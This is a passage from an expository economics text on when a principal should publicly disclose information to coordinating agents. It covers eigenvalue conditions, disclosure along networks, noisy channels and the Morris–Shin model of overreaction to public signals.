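In the two-agent example of the previous section, the threshold for a measurement of x₁ was 1/4 rather than 1/2 because the divisions already knew the average. The weights (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so the measurement gives information about both the average and the difference. The corresponding eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − 4β̃, and their mean, 1 − 2β̃, is positive when β̃ is below 1/2. Once the average is public, the valuable information about it is no longer new, and the remaining information, about the difference, helps only if β̃ is below 1/4.

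Between the two thresholds, the same measurement can lower or raise the principal's loss. The table shows this loss for β̃ = 0.4 and σ² = 1.

| What the divisions know exactly | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| x₁ | 1.8 |
| The average | 1 |
| Both | 1.6 |

Announcing x₁ lowers the loss by 0.2 if the divisions know nothing but raises it by 0.6 if they already know the average. A headquarters that evaluates two such reports separately could approve both and end up worse off than if it had published only the better one.

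The test extends to any earlier normally distributed public information. Let C be the matrix of variances and covariances that remain once the agents have used that information. The extra gain from the signal s is

c'CVCc/(c'Cc + κ²),

and its sign again does not depend on the noise. In larger organizations the average matters less for this test. If the principal wants every pair of n agents to match and the agents don't care, the threshold for a signal about one state is 1/(2(n − 1)) when nothing is public and 1/(2n) when the average is. With ten agents these are 1/18 and 1/20. They are close because one state out of ten provides little news about the average.

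### The average, and when to reveal everything

Tamura proves that the best public signal informs agents of the average state, regardless of the two graphs or the importance of coordination. As with two agents, news of the average moves all actions equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so (1, …, 1) is an eigenvector of V with eigenvalue 1. Announcing the average lowers the principal's loss by σ² for any number of agents. With a hundred independent states, that is one percent of the loss when agents have no information.

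The result concerns the best signal, and adding the average to another signal can raise the loss. Suppose two divisions with β = 0 already know x₁, and that β̃ = 1 and σ² = 1. Announcing the average raises the loss from 3 to 4, because the divisions can now work out x₂ as well.

Full revelation is optimal exactly when V is positive semidefinite. Tamura gives two conditions that guarantee this and are easier to check. When agents and principal share the same coordination weight, it is enough that the incentive graph contains every link in the synergy graph. If the weights differ, β must be at least β̃ on each link the principal cares about. The middle of V then adds at least as much for each squared gap as it subtracts, so x̂'Vx̂ cannot be negative. In particular, full revelation is optimal when every agent wants to match every other with at least the principal's weight.

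The other condition is that the principal's weight β̃ is at most 1/(2n), whatever the agents want. When n actions average zero, the squared gaps across all pairs sum to n times the sum of the squared actions. For each unit of squared movement, mismatch therefore lowers the principal's payoff by at most 2β̃n, and the better fit raises it by at least 1. The threshold is the familiar 1/4 for two agents and 1/200 for a hundred.

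That decline occurs partly because the principal's loss includes the mismatch between every pair of agents, and each agent belongs to n − 1 pairs. If the principal cared instead about each agent's average mismatch with the others, β̃ would equal some weight b divided by n − 1, and the condition would be b ≤ (n − 1)/(2n). This bound rises from 1/4 for two agents toward 1/2 as n grows. A large organization therefore has more reason to withhold information only if the total loss from mismatch grows with the number of pairs.

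### Fewer facts as coordination becomes more important

When neither condition holds, the best signal may reveal some facts about regional differences and not others. Suppose the drinks company adds a third division, which shares one bottling plant with division 1 and another with division 2. The company saves money when recipe 3 resembles recipe 1 or recipe 2, but gains nothing from similarity between recipes 1 and 2. The divisions care only about adaptation.

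V then has three eigenvectors. The vector (1, 1, 1), for the average, has eigenvalue 1. The vector (1, −1, 0), for the difference between regions 1 and 2, has eigenvalue 1 − 2β̃. The vector (1, 1, −2), for how far region 3 lies from the other two, has eigenvalue 1 − 6β̃. Information about the difference between regions 1 and 2 does less harm than information about how far region 3 lies from them, because recipe 3 stays midway while the other two move apart. With normally distributed states, the best public signal is as follows.

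| Principal's weight β̃ | What the best signal reveals |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/6 | All three local states |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | The average and x₁ − x₂ |
| Above 1/2 | The average only |

Tamura proves a general version of this pattern. When the principal and agents share one weight β, the number of statistics in the best signal never rises as β increases. The middle factor of V is I + 2β(L − L̃). If the mismatches the principal cares about outweigh the agents' own incentives along some direction, the value of that direction becomes negative once β is large enough, and stays negative as β rises further. The outer factors B change the eigenvalues but not how many are negative.

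He also proves that adding a link to the incentive graph never reduces the number of statistics, even if the principal gains nothing from that pair's matching. Suppose β̃ = 1 and divisions 1 and 2 start wanting to match each other with weight 1. The company doesn't benefit from the matching itself, but the new incentive makes the two divisions react less strongly to news about x₁ − x₂. The eigenvalue for that difference rises from −1 to 1/3, so the company should now announce the difference, and its loss falls from 2σ² to 5σ²/3. An incentive that looks pointless on its own can thus make it safe to share more information. Removing it to align the two graphs would make the best signal less informative.

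### Why the best signal is all or nothing

Tamura (2012) proved that when the states are normally distributed, the best public signal reveals some linear combinations of them exactly and provides no information about the rest. The table therefore has no row in which the headquarters announces x₁ − x₂ with some noise.

Take eigenvectors of V with length 1, and let Rⱼ be the revealed share of the combination of states whose weights form the j-th eigenvector. When the states are independent with equal variances, the gain from any public signal is

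σ²(ω₁R₁ + ω₂R₂ + … + ωₙRₙ),

where the ω's are the eigenvalues of V. Every share lies between 0 and 1, so the gain can never exceed σ² times the sum of the positive eigenvalues. A signal reaches this limit if it sets Rⱼ = 1 wherever ωⱼ is positive and Rⱼ = 0 wherever ωⱼ is negative. With normal states this is always possible. The combinations are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated normal variables are independent, so announcing some of them provides no information about the others.

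If precision is free, intermediate noise is never strictly best here either, because the gain is linear in each revealed share. If an eigenvalue is zero, any amount of noise does equally well.

Agents can still be partly informed about their own states, because an exact average of n independent states removes 1/n of the uncertainty about each. Their remaining uncertainty comes from what headquarters leaves out.

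Choosing which facts to combine can matter more than choosing how precisely to report them. Tamura noted in 2012 that many applied papers let the sender choose only how precise its messages are. Suppose a headquarters must publish a separate figure for each region and can adjust only the noise in each. With independent states, its gain is σ²(V₁₁R₁ + … + VₙₙRₙ), where Rᵢ is now the revealed share of region i's state, so it should again publish each figure exactly or not at all. With two divisions, β = 0, β̃ = 0.4 and σ² = 1, it publishes both figures and loses 1.6. If it could publish the average instead, it would lose only 1.

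### Which results need normality

The payoff formula holds for any distribution of states with finite variances, because its derivation requires only that estimation errors be uncorrelated with what agents know. Both of Tamura's conditions for full revelation also hold for any such distribution. In 2012 Tamura proved that, for any continuous distribution, full disclosure is optimal if and only if V is positive semidefinite. Disclosing nothing is optimal if and only if V has no positive eigenvalue, which never happens in the matching model because the average always has eigenvalue 1.

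The formula for a noisy signal and the recipe for the best partial signal both rely on normality, since otherwise expectations need not move in proportion to the signal. The upper limit on the gain applies to every distribution, but it may not be attainable. In Tamura's example, two independent states are uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 1/2, and V has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). The upper limit is about 0.1348, and the best announcement of a single weighted sum, 3x₁ + 2x₂, achieves about 0.1327. The shortfall is under two percent, so a planner who wrongly assumed normality would lose little in this example.

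### When local states are correlated

Hot weather may make customers in every region prefer less sugar, so the local states may move together. A measurement of x₁ then also changes what division 2 expects. For two divisions with β = 0 and a correlation of ρ between their states, the general test shows that a signal about x₁ helps when

β̃ < (1 + ρ²)/[2(1 − ρ)²].

The threshold is 1/2 for independent states and rises to 2.5 at ρ = 0.5, because both divisions react in the same direction. It falls to about 0.28 at ρ = −0.5 and approaches 1/4 as ρ approaches −1, where the measurement gives information almost entirely about the difference between the states.

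Correlation changes whether a given measurement helps, but it doesn't always change the best signal. Tamura shows that if every pair of states has the same correlation, the best signal is the same as for independent states. A positive common correlation makes the average more variable and the differences less variable, and a negative one does the reverse. This changes the size of the effect that news about the average or the differences has on the loss, but not whether the news helps. Announcing the average lowers the loss by σ²(1 − ρ + nρ). With a hundred agents and a correlation of 0.5, this removes about half of the loss under ignorance, compared with one percent when the states are independent.

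When correlations are unequal, the principal must use the eigenvectors of Σ^½VΣ^½, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states and Σ^½ is its square root. The statistics to disclose change, but their number stays the same as long as no state is an exact combination of the others.

*Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) gives an example with one sender and one receiver. The receiver estimates two quantities, m₁ and m₂, whose variances are 1 and 1.5. The sender wants the estimates to track 0.8m₁ and 0.2m₂. If the quantities are independent, the sender reveals m₁ exactly and reveals nothing about m₂. If their covariance is 0.3, announcing m₁ would also reveal something about m₂, so the sender's best announcement is approximately m₁ − 0.12m₂, which lowers the covariance between the announcement and m₂ from 0.3 to about 0.12.

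Ui's 2020 paper gives a formula for the best public signal that also works when some states are exact combinations of others. The paper writes the n states as combinations of k independent sources of uncertainty, where k may be smaller than n, and applies the eigenvalue rule to those sources. The formula covers any game with quadratic payoffs and a unique linear equilibrium, including price and quantity competition between firms.

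If all agents face one common state, k is 1 and the rule depends only on the sum of all the entries of the matrix that plays the role of V. The principal should reveal the state if the sum is positive and reveal nothing if it is negative. In the matching model the sum is always n, so the principal should reveal a local state that all agents share. The agents would all make the same choice anyway, and they disagree with the principal only about how much gaps between choices matter.

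Other games can give the opposite answer. In one of Ui's examples, several people contribute to a public good, knowing how productive contributions are but not what contributing will cost. If there are at least three contributors, a planner who wants to maximize their total payoff should tell them nothing about the costs. Output has diminishing returns and does not depend on the costs, so variation in contributions lowers it on average. Each contributor considers only their own share of that loss. If the uncertainty is about productivity instead, full disclosure is best, because everyone gains when contributions rise and fall with productivity.

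All these results are about public signals. If the designer can send each agent a different message, adding noise can be optimal even when precision is free. Ui and Masaki Miyashita showed this in later work for some games in which agents respond to one common state.

### When the channel itself is noisy

So far the principal has been able to transmit an exact figure. Munif and colleagues also study a sender whose message reaches the receiver with added noise. The sender can reduce the effect of the noise by amplifying the message, but it pays a price p for each unit of the message's mean square, which engineers call its power. For a headquarters, the price could stand for the staff time needed to make a report clear.

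In the simplest version, the receiver sets its action equal to its estimate of one state with variance σ², and the sender wants the action to equal a times the state. When the channel is noiseless and messages are free, the sender reveals everything if a exceeds 1/2 and nothing if a is below 1/2. This agrees with the two-agent result that news helps when agents respond to it less than twice as strongly as the principal would like. Here the receiver responds with strength 1 and the sender would like strength a, so the condition is 1 < 2a. Adding a constant to the sender's target doesn't change the result, because no disclosure rule can change the average estimate.

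If the channel adds noise of variance κ², a message with power P achieves a revealed share of P/(P + κ²). The authors use a limit from information theory to show that no coding scheme, however elaborate, can do better than this, and that simply multiplying the state by a constant achieves it. The sender then minimizes

(2a − 1)σ²(1 − R) + pP.

If a is at most 1/2, it sends nothing at any price. If a is above 1/2, it communicates only when the price is below

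p̄ = (2a − 1)σ²/κ²,

and its best revealed share works out to R = 1 − √(p/p̄).

With σ² = 1, κ² = 0.5 and a = 1, the price limit is 2. The sender reveals 90 percent of the variance at a price of 0.02 and half at a price of 0.5. If a falls to 0.75, the limit falls to 1, and the sender reveals only about 29 percent at a price of 0.5. Disagreement therefore reduces precision gradually when messages have a price, whereas with free messages it has no effect until a falls to 1/2.

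Partial precision is now strictly best because of the price p. Noise alone would not make it so, since the revealed share approaches 1 as p approaches zero for any a above 1/2. Channel noise matters because it determines how much power a given level of precision requires.

For several states, Munif and colleagues find that the exact price limit is the same p̄ as for one state when the states are independent with equal variances, the noise terms are too, and the sender wants every estimate scaled by the same a. For unequal variances, they derive a condition from a lower bound on the sender's cost and describe it as necessary for communication, but it is not necessary in general. For example, with two independent states of variances 100 and 0.01, channel noise of variance 1 on each, and a = 1, their condition requires a price below 1, but the sender gains from transmitting only the first state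 at any price below 100.

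## Which facts to disclose when coordination runs along a network

The eigenvalue test works for any pair of graphs, but it is hard to tell in advance which facts will pass. The answer is clearer when the principal gains equally from matching between every pair of agents, while each agent wants to match only some of the others. In the drinks company, similar recipes in any two regions might save money on ingredients, but each manager might care only about matching the neighboring regions, where customers cross the border and compare. The synergy graph then links every pair of divisions, and the incentive graph links only neighbors. Tamura shows that in this case the incentive graph determines which statistics the headquarters should consider disclosing, and the coordination weight determines how many of them it should disclose. Below, β is the weight of both the agents and the principal,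 except where the two weights appear separately.

### A threshold for each pattern of differences

Each eigenvector of the Laplacian matrix L of the incentive graph is a pattern of numbers, one for each agent. If the squares of these numbers add up to 1, the eigenvalue λ is the sum of the squared gaps between linked agents' numbers. No eigenvalue can therefore be negative, as Mohar (1991) notes in the survey *The Laplacian Spectrum of Graphs*. The pattern with equal entries has no gaps, so its eigenvalue is λ₁ = 0. Every other pattern has entries that sum to zero. The eigenvalues of these patterns, in rising order, are λ₂ to λₙ.

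In any pattern that sums to zero, the squared gaps between all pairs of agents add up to n. Of this total, λⱼ comes from pairs who want to match each other, and the remaining n − λⱼ comes from pairs whose matching matters only to the principal.

Each pattern has its own statistic, a sum of the local states weighted by the pattern's entries. When agents learn this statistic, their actions follow the same pattern but on a smaller scale, reduced by the factor 1/(1 + βλⱼ). The matrix V from the previous section has the same eigenvectors as L, and for j ≥ 2 its eigenvalues are

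ωⱼ = [1 − 2β(n − λⱼ)]/(1 + βλⱼ)².

The principal should disclose the statistic exactly when this is not negative, that is, when

β ≤ 1/[2(n − λⱼ)].

If λⱼ = n, the condition holds for every β. The average, which belongs to λ₁, is always worth disclosing.

Gaps between linked agents drop out of the numerator, so only gaps between unlinked agents count against disclosure. Linked agents react cautiously to news that separates them, and at a shared weight the benefit of this caution exactly offsets the principal's loss from the remaining gap. The principal should therefore favor facts that distinguish linked agents from each other over facts that distinguish unlinked agents.

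Tamura illustrates this with households arranged in a ring. Each coordinates with its two neighbors on matters such as security, while the city wants all of them to coordinate. With six households, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. The city should disclose all six statistics if β is at most 1/10, four if it is between 1/10 and 1/6, two if it is between 1/6 and 1/4, and only the average if it is higher. As β rises, the last statistic the city stops disclosing is the difference between the odd-numbered and even-numbered households, which separates every household from both its neighbors.

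### What the second smallest and the largest eigenvalue decide

The smallest threshold belongs to λ₂, the *algebraic connectivity* of the network, so full revelation is best exactly when β is at most 1/[2(n − λ₂)]. Mohar's survey includes the fact that λ₂ is positive only if the network is connected, meaning that a chain of links joins any two agents. If the network splits into isolated groups, λ₂ is 0 and the threshold is 1/(2n). Full revelation is best for any network when β is below this value.

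The threshold for λₙ is the largest, at 1/[2(n − λₙ)]. Once β exceeds it, the principal should disclose only the average. If λₙ = n, which happens whenever one agent is linked to all the others, no finite β exceeds the threshold, so the principal always has something else worth disclosing. The value of this extra information shrinks as β grows, because agents who care strongly about matching hardly react to it. Tamura proves that the total gain from the best signal approaches σ², the gain from disclosing the average alone.

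Mohar also reports that a new link never lowers any eigenvalue and raises the sum of the eigenvalues by 2. In this setting, new links between agents can therefore raise the thresholds but never lower them.

### One central agent

Suppose the company has three divisions, and division 1 makes the flagship version of the drink. Division 1 wants to match divisions 2 and 3, and each of them wants to match division 1, but divisions 2 and 3 don't try to match each other. Graph theorists call this network a star. Tamura compares it to a research lab whose members each coordinate with the principal investigator but not with one another, even though the project needs them to collaborate.

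The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The pattern for λ = 1 is (0, 1, −1), the difference between the two outer divisions, and its threshold is 1/4. The pattern for λ = 3 is (2, −1, −1), which compares the flagship region (region 1) with the other two and has no upper threshold. With β = 0.5, the eigenvalue of V is −0.44 for the first pattern and 0.16 for the second. Headquarters should therefore withhold x₂ − x₃ and disclose how the flagship region differs from the others. For divisions that know the average, learning this difference is equivalent to learning x₁.

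Suppose that the average is 10 and the local states are 10, 11 and 9. If the divisions know this, they choose about 10, 10.67 and 9.33, and the headquarters loses 2.89. If they know only the average, they all choose 10 and the headquarters loses 2. Most of the loss under full information, 1.78, comes from the gap between recipes 2 and 3, which neither of those divisions cares about. If the states are instead 12, 9 and 9, informed divisions choose 10.8, 9.6 and 9.6, which lowers the headquarters' loss from 6 to 5.04. Recipes 2 and 3 are then the same, and the only gaps are between recipe 1 and the other two, which the divisions are trying to close.

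The next table gives the expected loss over all possible states, with σ² = 1.

| What the three divisions know exactly | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| The average | 2 |
| The average and x₁ (the core agent) | 1.84 |
| The average and x₂ (an outer agent) | 2.29 |
| All three states | 2.28 |

Once the average is public, revealing the core agent's state gains 0.16σ², while revealing an outer agent's state loses 0.29σ², which is slightly worse than full revelation. Revealing an outer agent's state removes three quarters of the uncertainty about x₂ − x₃, which is harmful for the divisions to learn, but only a quarter of the uncertainty about how region 1 differs from the other two, which is useful for them to learn.

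Tamura derives a general formula for such announcements, which he calls a plus-one policy. If qⱼ(i) is agent i's entry in pattern j, revealing agent i's state in addition to the average gains

σ² · [n/(n − 1)] · Σⱼ ωⱼqⱼ(i)²,

where the sum runs over j = 2, …, n. The best agent to choose is one with large entries in the patterns that have the highest ωⱼ. The ranking of agents is the same if the principal announces one state without the average, though the gains differ. In the three-division example, x₁ on its own gains 0.44σ² and x₂ on its own gains 0.14σ², because each announcement then also gives news about the average.

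In a star with n agents, all the differences among the outer agents have the same threshold, 1/[2(n − 1)]. Once β exceeds this threshold, the best signal contains two statistics instead of n: the core agent's state and the average of the outer agents' states. Announcing the core agent's state may add little. With a hundred agents and β = 0.5, it adds only about 0.0004σ² to the gain from announcing the average.

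*Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that public news can lower welfare even in networks with a core of central agents and a periphery, when agents adapt to a common state.

### Two isolated groups

Suppose instead that the agents form two *cliques*, or fully linked groups, of m and n − m members, where m is the smaller number. Each agent wants to match everyone else in their own clique and no one in the other. Tamura gives the example of two departments that work independently under one central authority.

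With two groups, there are three kinds of differences. The difference between the two group averages has λ = 0 and a threshold of 1/(2n). Differences within the smaller group have λ = m and a threshold of 1/[2(n − m)], and differences within the larger group have λ = n − m and a threshold of 1/(2m). The table applies these formulas to ten divisions split into groups of three and seven.

| Coordination weight β | What the best signal reveals | Number of statistics |
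|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.050 | All local states | 10 |
| 0.050 to 0.071 | All but the difference between the group averages | 9 |
| 0.071 to 0.167 | The overall average and the differences within the group of seven | 7 |
| Above 0.167 | The overall average only | 1 |

Tamura lists these phases in the opposite order, with only the average disclosed at low β. This contradicts his general rule, which gives the order shown here.

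To follow the third row, the headquarters would publish the overall average and how each of the seven regions in the larger group differs in taste from that group's average. This signal removes about 96 percent of the uncertainty about each local state in the larger group, but only 10 percent in the smaller one. Members of the larger group get more information because each has six colleagues to match rather than two, so they respond less strongly when they learn that their regions differ.

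The headquarters first withholds the difference between the groups, the fact to which neither group would react cautiously. Tamura notes a connection with spectral clustering, which finds groups in a network by using the pattern belonging to λ₂ to decide where to split it.

The opposite kind of network reverses this advice. Suppose the two groups are sales offices and factories, and every office wants to match every factory, but members of the same group don't care about matching each other. The difference between the group averages then has λ = n, so the headquarters should disclose it at any β. When β is above 1/(2m), the best signal consists of only the two group averages.

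### Large random networks

Tamura simulated bigger organizations, using two standard models of random networks for the incentive graph. He still assumed that the principal values matching between every pair of agents. In the Erdős–Rényi model, each pair has the same independent chance of a link, so most agents have a similar number of links. In the Barabási–Albert model, new agents tend to link to those who already have many links, which produces a few highly connected hubs. For each setting, he generated 100 networks and counted how many statistics the best signal contained as β varied. He compared the two models using networks of 100 agents.

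If such a network had no links, the best signal would contain all 100 statistics for β up to 0.005 and only the average above that. In the Erdős–Rényi networks with few links, the principal mostly chose one of these two extremes. More links raised the number of statistics in the best signal and widened the range of β over which it revealed some facts and withheld others.

Hubs changed the pattern of disclosure even when the average number of links was the same. In the Barabási–Albert networks, the principal disclosed other statistics besides the average at values of β where it disclosed only the average in the Erdős–Rényi networks, and it added statistics more gradually as β fell. News about a hub does little damage to coordination because the agents around the hub want to match it. Both models reached full revelation at about the same β, close to 0.005, because λ₂ was similar, although λₙ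 differed widely.

These simulations give both sides the same small weight. At β = 0.005, an agent with four neighbors puts 98 percent of the weight on its own expected state when choosing an action, so the simulated agents barely coordinate in the range where the best signal changes. If the principal's weight β̃ differs from the agents' weight β, the rule becomes

β̃ ≤ 1/(2n) + βλⱼ/n.

In a network of 100 agents with λ₂ = 2 and λₙ = 20, partial disclosure under a shared weight is best only when that weight is between about 0.0051 and 0.0063. If the agents' weight is 1, partial disclosure is best when β̃ is between 0.025 and 0.205. The structure of the network therefore matters much more when agents care strongly about their neighbors. In any connected network, a large enough β makes full revelation best, whatever β̃ is. In a network of isolated groups, no β is large enough, because λ₂ is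 zero.

Calculating λₙ requires knowing the whole network, so Tamura checked whether the largest number of links held by any agent, dₘₐₓ, could be used to approximate it. In all 1,000 simulated networks, 500 from each model, λₙ lay between dₘₐₓ + 1 and dₘₐₓ + 5. If the best-connected of 100 agents has 15 links, the shared weight above which the principal should disclose only the average lies between 0.0060 and 0.0063. Kim and Motter (2007), in *Ensemble averageability in network spectra*, had found that the ratio of λₙ to dₘₐₓ + 1 has a stable average in random networks with hubs. Tamura found a similar but looser relation for λ₂, which was never above the smallest number of links held by any agent and never more than 5 below it.

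Real organizations may not resemble these random networks, in which case both approximations can fail badly. For example, if 100 agents form two isolated groups of 50, and every agent has 49 links, the approximation puts λ₂ between 44 and 49. This implies that the principal should reveal everything for β up to at least 0.0089, but the true λ₂ is 0 and the true threshold is 0.005. *Network synchronization* (2007) points out that, in general, the numbers of links provide no simple lower bound for λ₂. The approximation for λₙ fails for 50 offices and 50 factories that care only about matching across the two groups. In this case dₘₐₓ is 50 but λₙ is 100, so the principal should never limit itself to the average.

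### Whose circumstances the best signal describes

The best signal usually reveals more about some agents' local states than about others'. If each pattern is scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, the revealed share of xᵢ is the sum of agent i's squared entries in the patterns the principal discloses. In the three-agent star with β = 0.5, this share is 1 for the core agent and 1/2 for each outer agent.

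Shimono and Tamura (2025), in *Laplacian Eigenvector Centrality*, use this sum to measure how central each agent is. Their measure of order r adds an agent's squared entries in the equal-entry pattern and in the r patterns with the largest eigenvalues. It equals the agent's revealed share when the best signal contains r + 1 statistics. The agents' scores always sum to r + 1, and an agent with only one link never scores higher than its neighbor.

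One illustration uses the marriage network of 16 prominent families in Florence. At order 1, the Medici score 0.85, which means that if these families were agents in the model and the best signal contained two statistics, it would remove 85 percent of the uncertainty about the Medici's local state. At order 3, the Strozzi and Guadagni families also stand out, with scores between 0.62 and 0.66.

Shimono and Tamura computed the scores for random networks of 100 to 600 agents, with r equal to a fifth of the number of agents. In networks with hubs, the bottom 70 percent of agents scored close to zero and the top 15 percent scored far higher. A principal that followed the rule in these networks would tell everyone a lot about the circumstances of a few well-connected agents and very little about anyone else's. In Erdős–Rényi networks, the scores varied more smoothly.

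An agent with more links can have a lower score. Shimono and Tamura give an example in which an agent with two links scores 0.132 and a neighbor with three links scores 0.129. Tamura adds that a new link can reduce how much the best signal reveals about the agent who gains it.

The measure's one empirical application uses data from 43 Indian villages where a lender introduced microfinance and relied on local leaders to spread the word. On their own, the leaders' scores had no significant relation to how many other households took part. When Shimono and Tamura controlled for eigenvector centrality, a standard measure that is higher for people linked to well-connected people, higher scores were associated with lower participation. They suggest that leaders with higher scores face pressure to coordinate with others. The study did not vary what the villagers were told, so it doesn't test the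 disclosure rule.

### What the principal would have to know

To apply the rule in full, the principal needs to know both coordination weights and every link in the incentive graph. An organization chart may not be enough, because the links represent what people want rather than whom they report to. Tamura concedes that complete knowledge of the network is often impractical, particularly when the wish to coordinate comes from social preferences. The agents in the model must also know the network, since each has to predict how its neighbors will respond to their own neighbors.

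The two extreme policies require less knowledge of the network. Because extra links never lower an eigenvalue, a principal that knows only some of the links can calculate λ₂ from those and use the result as a lower bound. Suppose a headquarters with ten divisions knows only that the flagship division and each of the others want to match each other with weight 1. These links form a star, for which λ₂ = 1, so full revelation is best for any β̃ up to 0.15, whatever other links exist. Without this knowledge, the headquarters could be sure that full revelation is best only for β̃ up to 0.05.

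The principal needs an upper bound on λₙ to justify disclosing only the average. According to Mohar, λₙ in any network is at most the largest combined number of links held by any two linked agents. If none of 100 agents has more than 10 links, λₙ is at most 20. With a shared weight, the principal should then disclose only the average if β is above 0.00625 and everything if β is below 0.005. The principal needs more detail about the network only if β is between these values.

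Choosing a partial signal requires knowing the patterns themselves, and a mistake about them can lose more than the right choice gains. In the three-division example, announcing the flagship region's state in addition to the average gains 0.16σ², but announcing another region's state by mistake loses 0.29σ². Headquarters should make the extra announcement only if it is at least 65 percent sure which division is the core agent. Otherwise it does better to publish the average alone, which requires no knowledge of the network.

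## When agents also have private information: overreaction to the public signal

So far the agents have known only what the principal told them, but real managers also learn from their own customers. In the two-division example where only the agents wanted to match, more precision always helped the headquarters. The wish to match made the divisions respond too weakly to what they learned, but a weak response was still better than none. When agents also have private signals about a state they share, the same wish makes them respond too strongly to the public signal. A more precise public signal can then raise the principal's loss, even if the principal doesn't mind a mismatch.

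### One state and two signals

The standard model of this problem comes from Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). They had central banks and financial markets in mind, but the drinks company can also illustrate the model. Suppose the company has a very large number of divisions and customers everywhere share the same taste, θ. All divisions then have the same local state. This is a *common-state model*, in which every agent wants to match both a single unknown state and the other agents.

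Headquarters publishes a signal y = θ + η about the only state, θ, with precision τ_y. Division i also gets a private signal xᵢ = θ + εᵢ from its own customers, with precision τ_x. All errors are normal and independent. Morris and Shin assume that agents have no other information about θ, so every value is equally likely before the signals arrive.

Agent i's loss is

(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² + r(Lᵢ − L̄),

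where Lᵢ is the average squared gap between agent i's action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over all agents. The coordination weight r lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier notation, r equals β/(1 + β). So r = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1 and r = 0.75 to β = 3.

Because L̄ is subtracted, an agent gains from coordination only by being closer to the others than the average agent is. Economists call such games beauty contests, after Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants pick. When Morris and Shin add up all the agents' losses, the coordination terms cancel, and after division by 1 − r only the average of (aᵢ − θ)² remains. Their principal therefore cares only about adaptation, like the headquarters with β̃ = 0.

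### Why agents lean on the public signal

Agent i's best choice is a weighted average of two expectations,

aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[ā],

where ā is the average action and Eᵢ is agent i's expectation given both signals. The best estimate of the state weights each signal by its precision:

Eᵢ[θ] = (τ_y y + τ_x xᵢ)/(τ_y + τ_x).

Suppose all the other agents give weight w to the public signal and 1 − w to their private signals. With so many agents the private errors average out, so ā = wy + (1 − w)θ. Agent i knows y exactly but has to estimate θ. Putting this into the best choice gives

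aᵢ = rw·y + (1 − rw)Eᵢ[θ].

The public signal now counts twice, once as evidence about the state and once as a forecast of what the others will do. The weight on xᵢ is (1 − rw)τ_x/(τ_x + τ_y). In equilibrium this must equal 1 − w, and solving for w gives

w = τ_y/[τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x].

The best estimate gives the public signal a weight of w* = τ_y/(τ_y + τ_x), which is smaller than the equilibrium weight whenever r is positive. In equilibrium, agents act as if their private signals had only 1 − r times their true precision. With r = 0.75 and both precisions equal to 1, the best weight is 0.5 and the equilibrium weight is 0.8. In this example, a division that sees a public signal of 12 and a private signal of 10 expects a taste of 11 but chooses a sweetness of 11.6.

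Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium by following the agents' guesses about one another's guesses. With equal precisions, an agent estimating the state gives its private signal a weight of 1/2. To guess another agent's estimate, it must guess that agent's private signal, and its best guess of that signal is its own estimate of the state. Its own private signal therefore has a weight of only 1/4 in this second guess. The weight is 1/8 in the third guess and keeps halving, so later guesses are closer to the public signal. An agent's action is a weighted average of all these guesses, with more weight on the later ones when r is higher, so even rational agents overreact to the public signal.

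### What the extra weight costs

As before, the gap between an agent's action and the state splits into the action's departure from the best estimate and the error in that estimate. The departure is (w − w*)(y − xᵢ), which makes the principal's expected loss per agent

1/(τ_x + τ_y) + (w − w*)²(1/τ_x + 1/τ_y).

The first term is the estimation error and the second is the coordination distortion. Written out, the distortion is

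r²τ_xτ_y/{(τ_x + τ_y)[τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x]²}.

The table gives the values for r = 0.75 and τ_x = 1.

| Public precision τ_y | Best weight w* | Equilibrium weight w | Estimation error | Distortion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
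| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

A slightly informative public signal raises the loss from 1 to 1.33. It reduces the estimation error by only 0.11, but the agents give it three times the best weight, and because they all see the same signal, its error moves all their actions in the same direction. As the signal becomes more precise, the distortion peaks and then shrinks, because the best weight approaches 1 and the agents can overreact only slightly. In the models with only public signals, by contrast, the distortion rose steadily with the revealed share.

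Adding the two terms gives a total loss of

[τ_y + (1 − r)²τ_x]/[τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x]².

Differentiating this with respect to τ_y shows that a small increase in public precision lowers the loss when

τ_y/τ_x > (2r − 1)(1 − r).

If r is at most 1/2, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and a more precise public signal always helps. Above 1/2, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of 1/8 at r = 3/4 and falls back to zero as r approaches 1. A small increase in the public signal's precision can therefore do harm only when that signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private signal.

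Whether the principal should publish at all is a separate question. For a given precision, the loss is a parabola in the weight w, with its lowest point at w*, and w = 0 is equivalent to silence. As with the two divisions' response to news about their differences, publishing therefore beats silence exactly when agents give the signal less than twice the best weight. This gives the condition

τ_y > (2r − 1)τ_x.

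With r = 0.75 and τ_x = 1, the break-even precision is 0.5. Between 0.125 and 0.5, making the signal more precise lowers the loss, but the principal would still do better to send no signal. The break-even precision is above 0.125 because the gains beyond that point must first offset the harm done by the earlier, least informative units of precision. If the principal can choose any precision up to some limit at no cost, it should choose either the limit or zero.

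Overreaction disappears when agents have no private signals (τ_x = 0). Every agent then chooses a = y, and the loss is 1/τ_y, which falls as the public signal becomes more precise. The agents still want to match each other, but this doesn't distort their choices because they have no private evidence to underweight.

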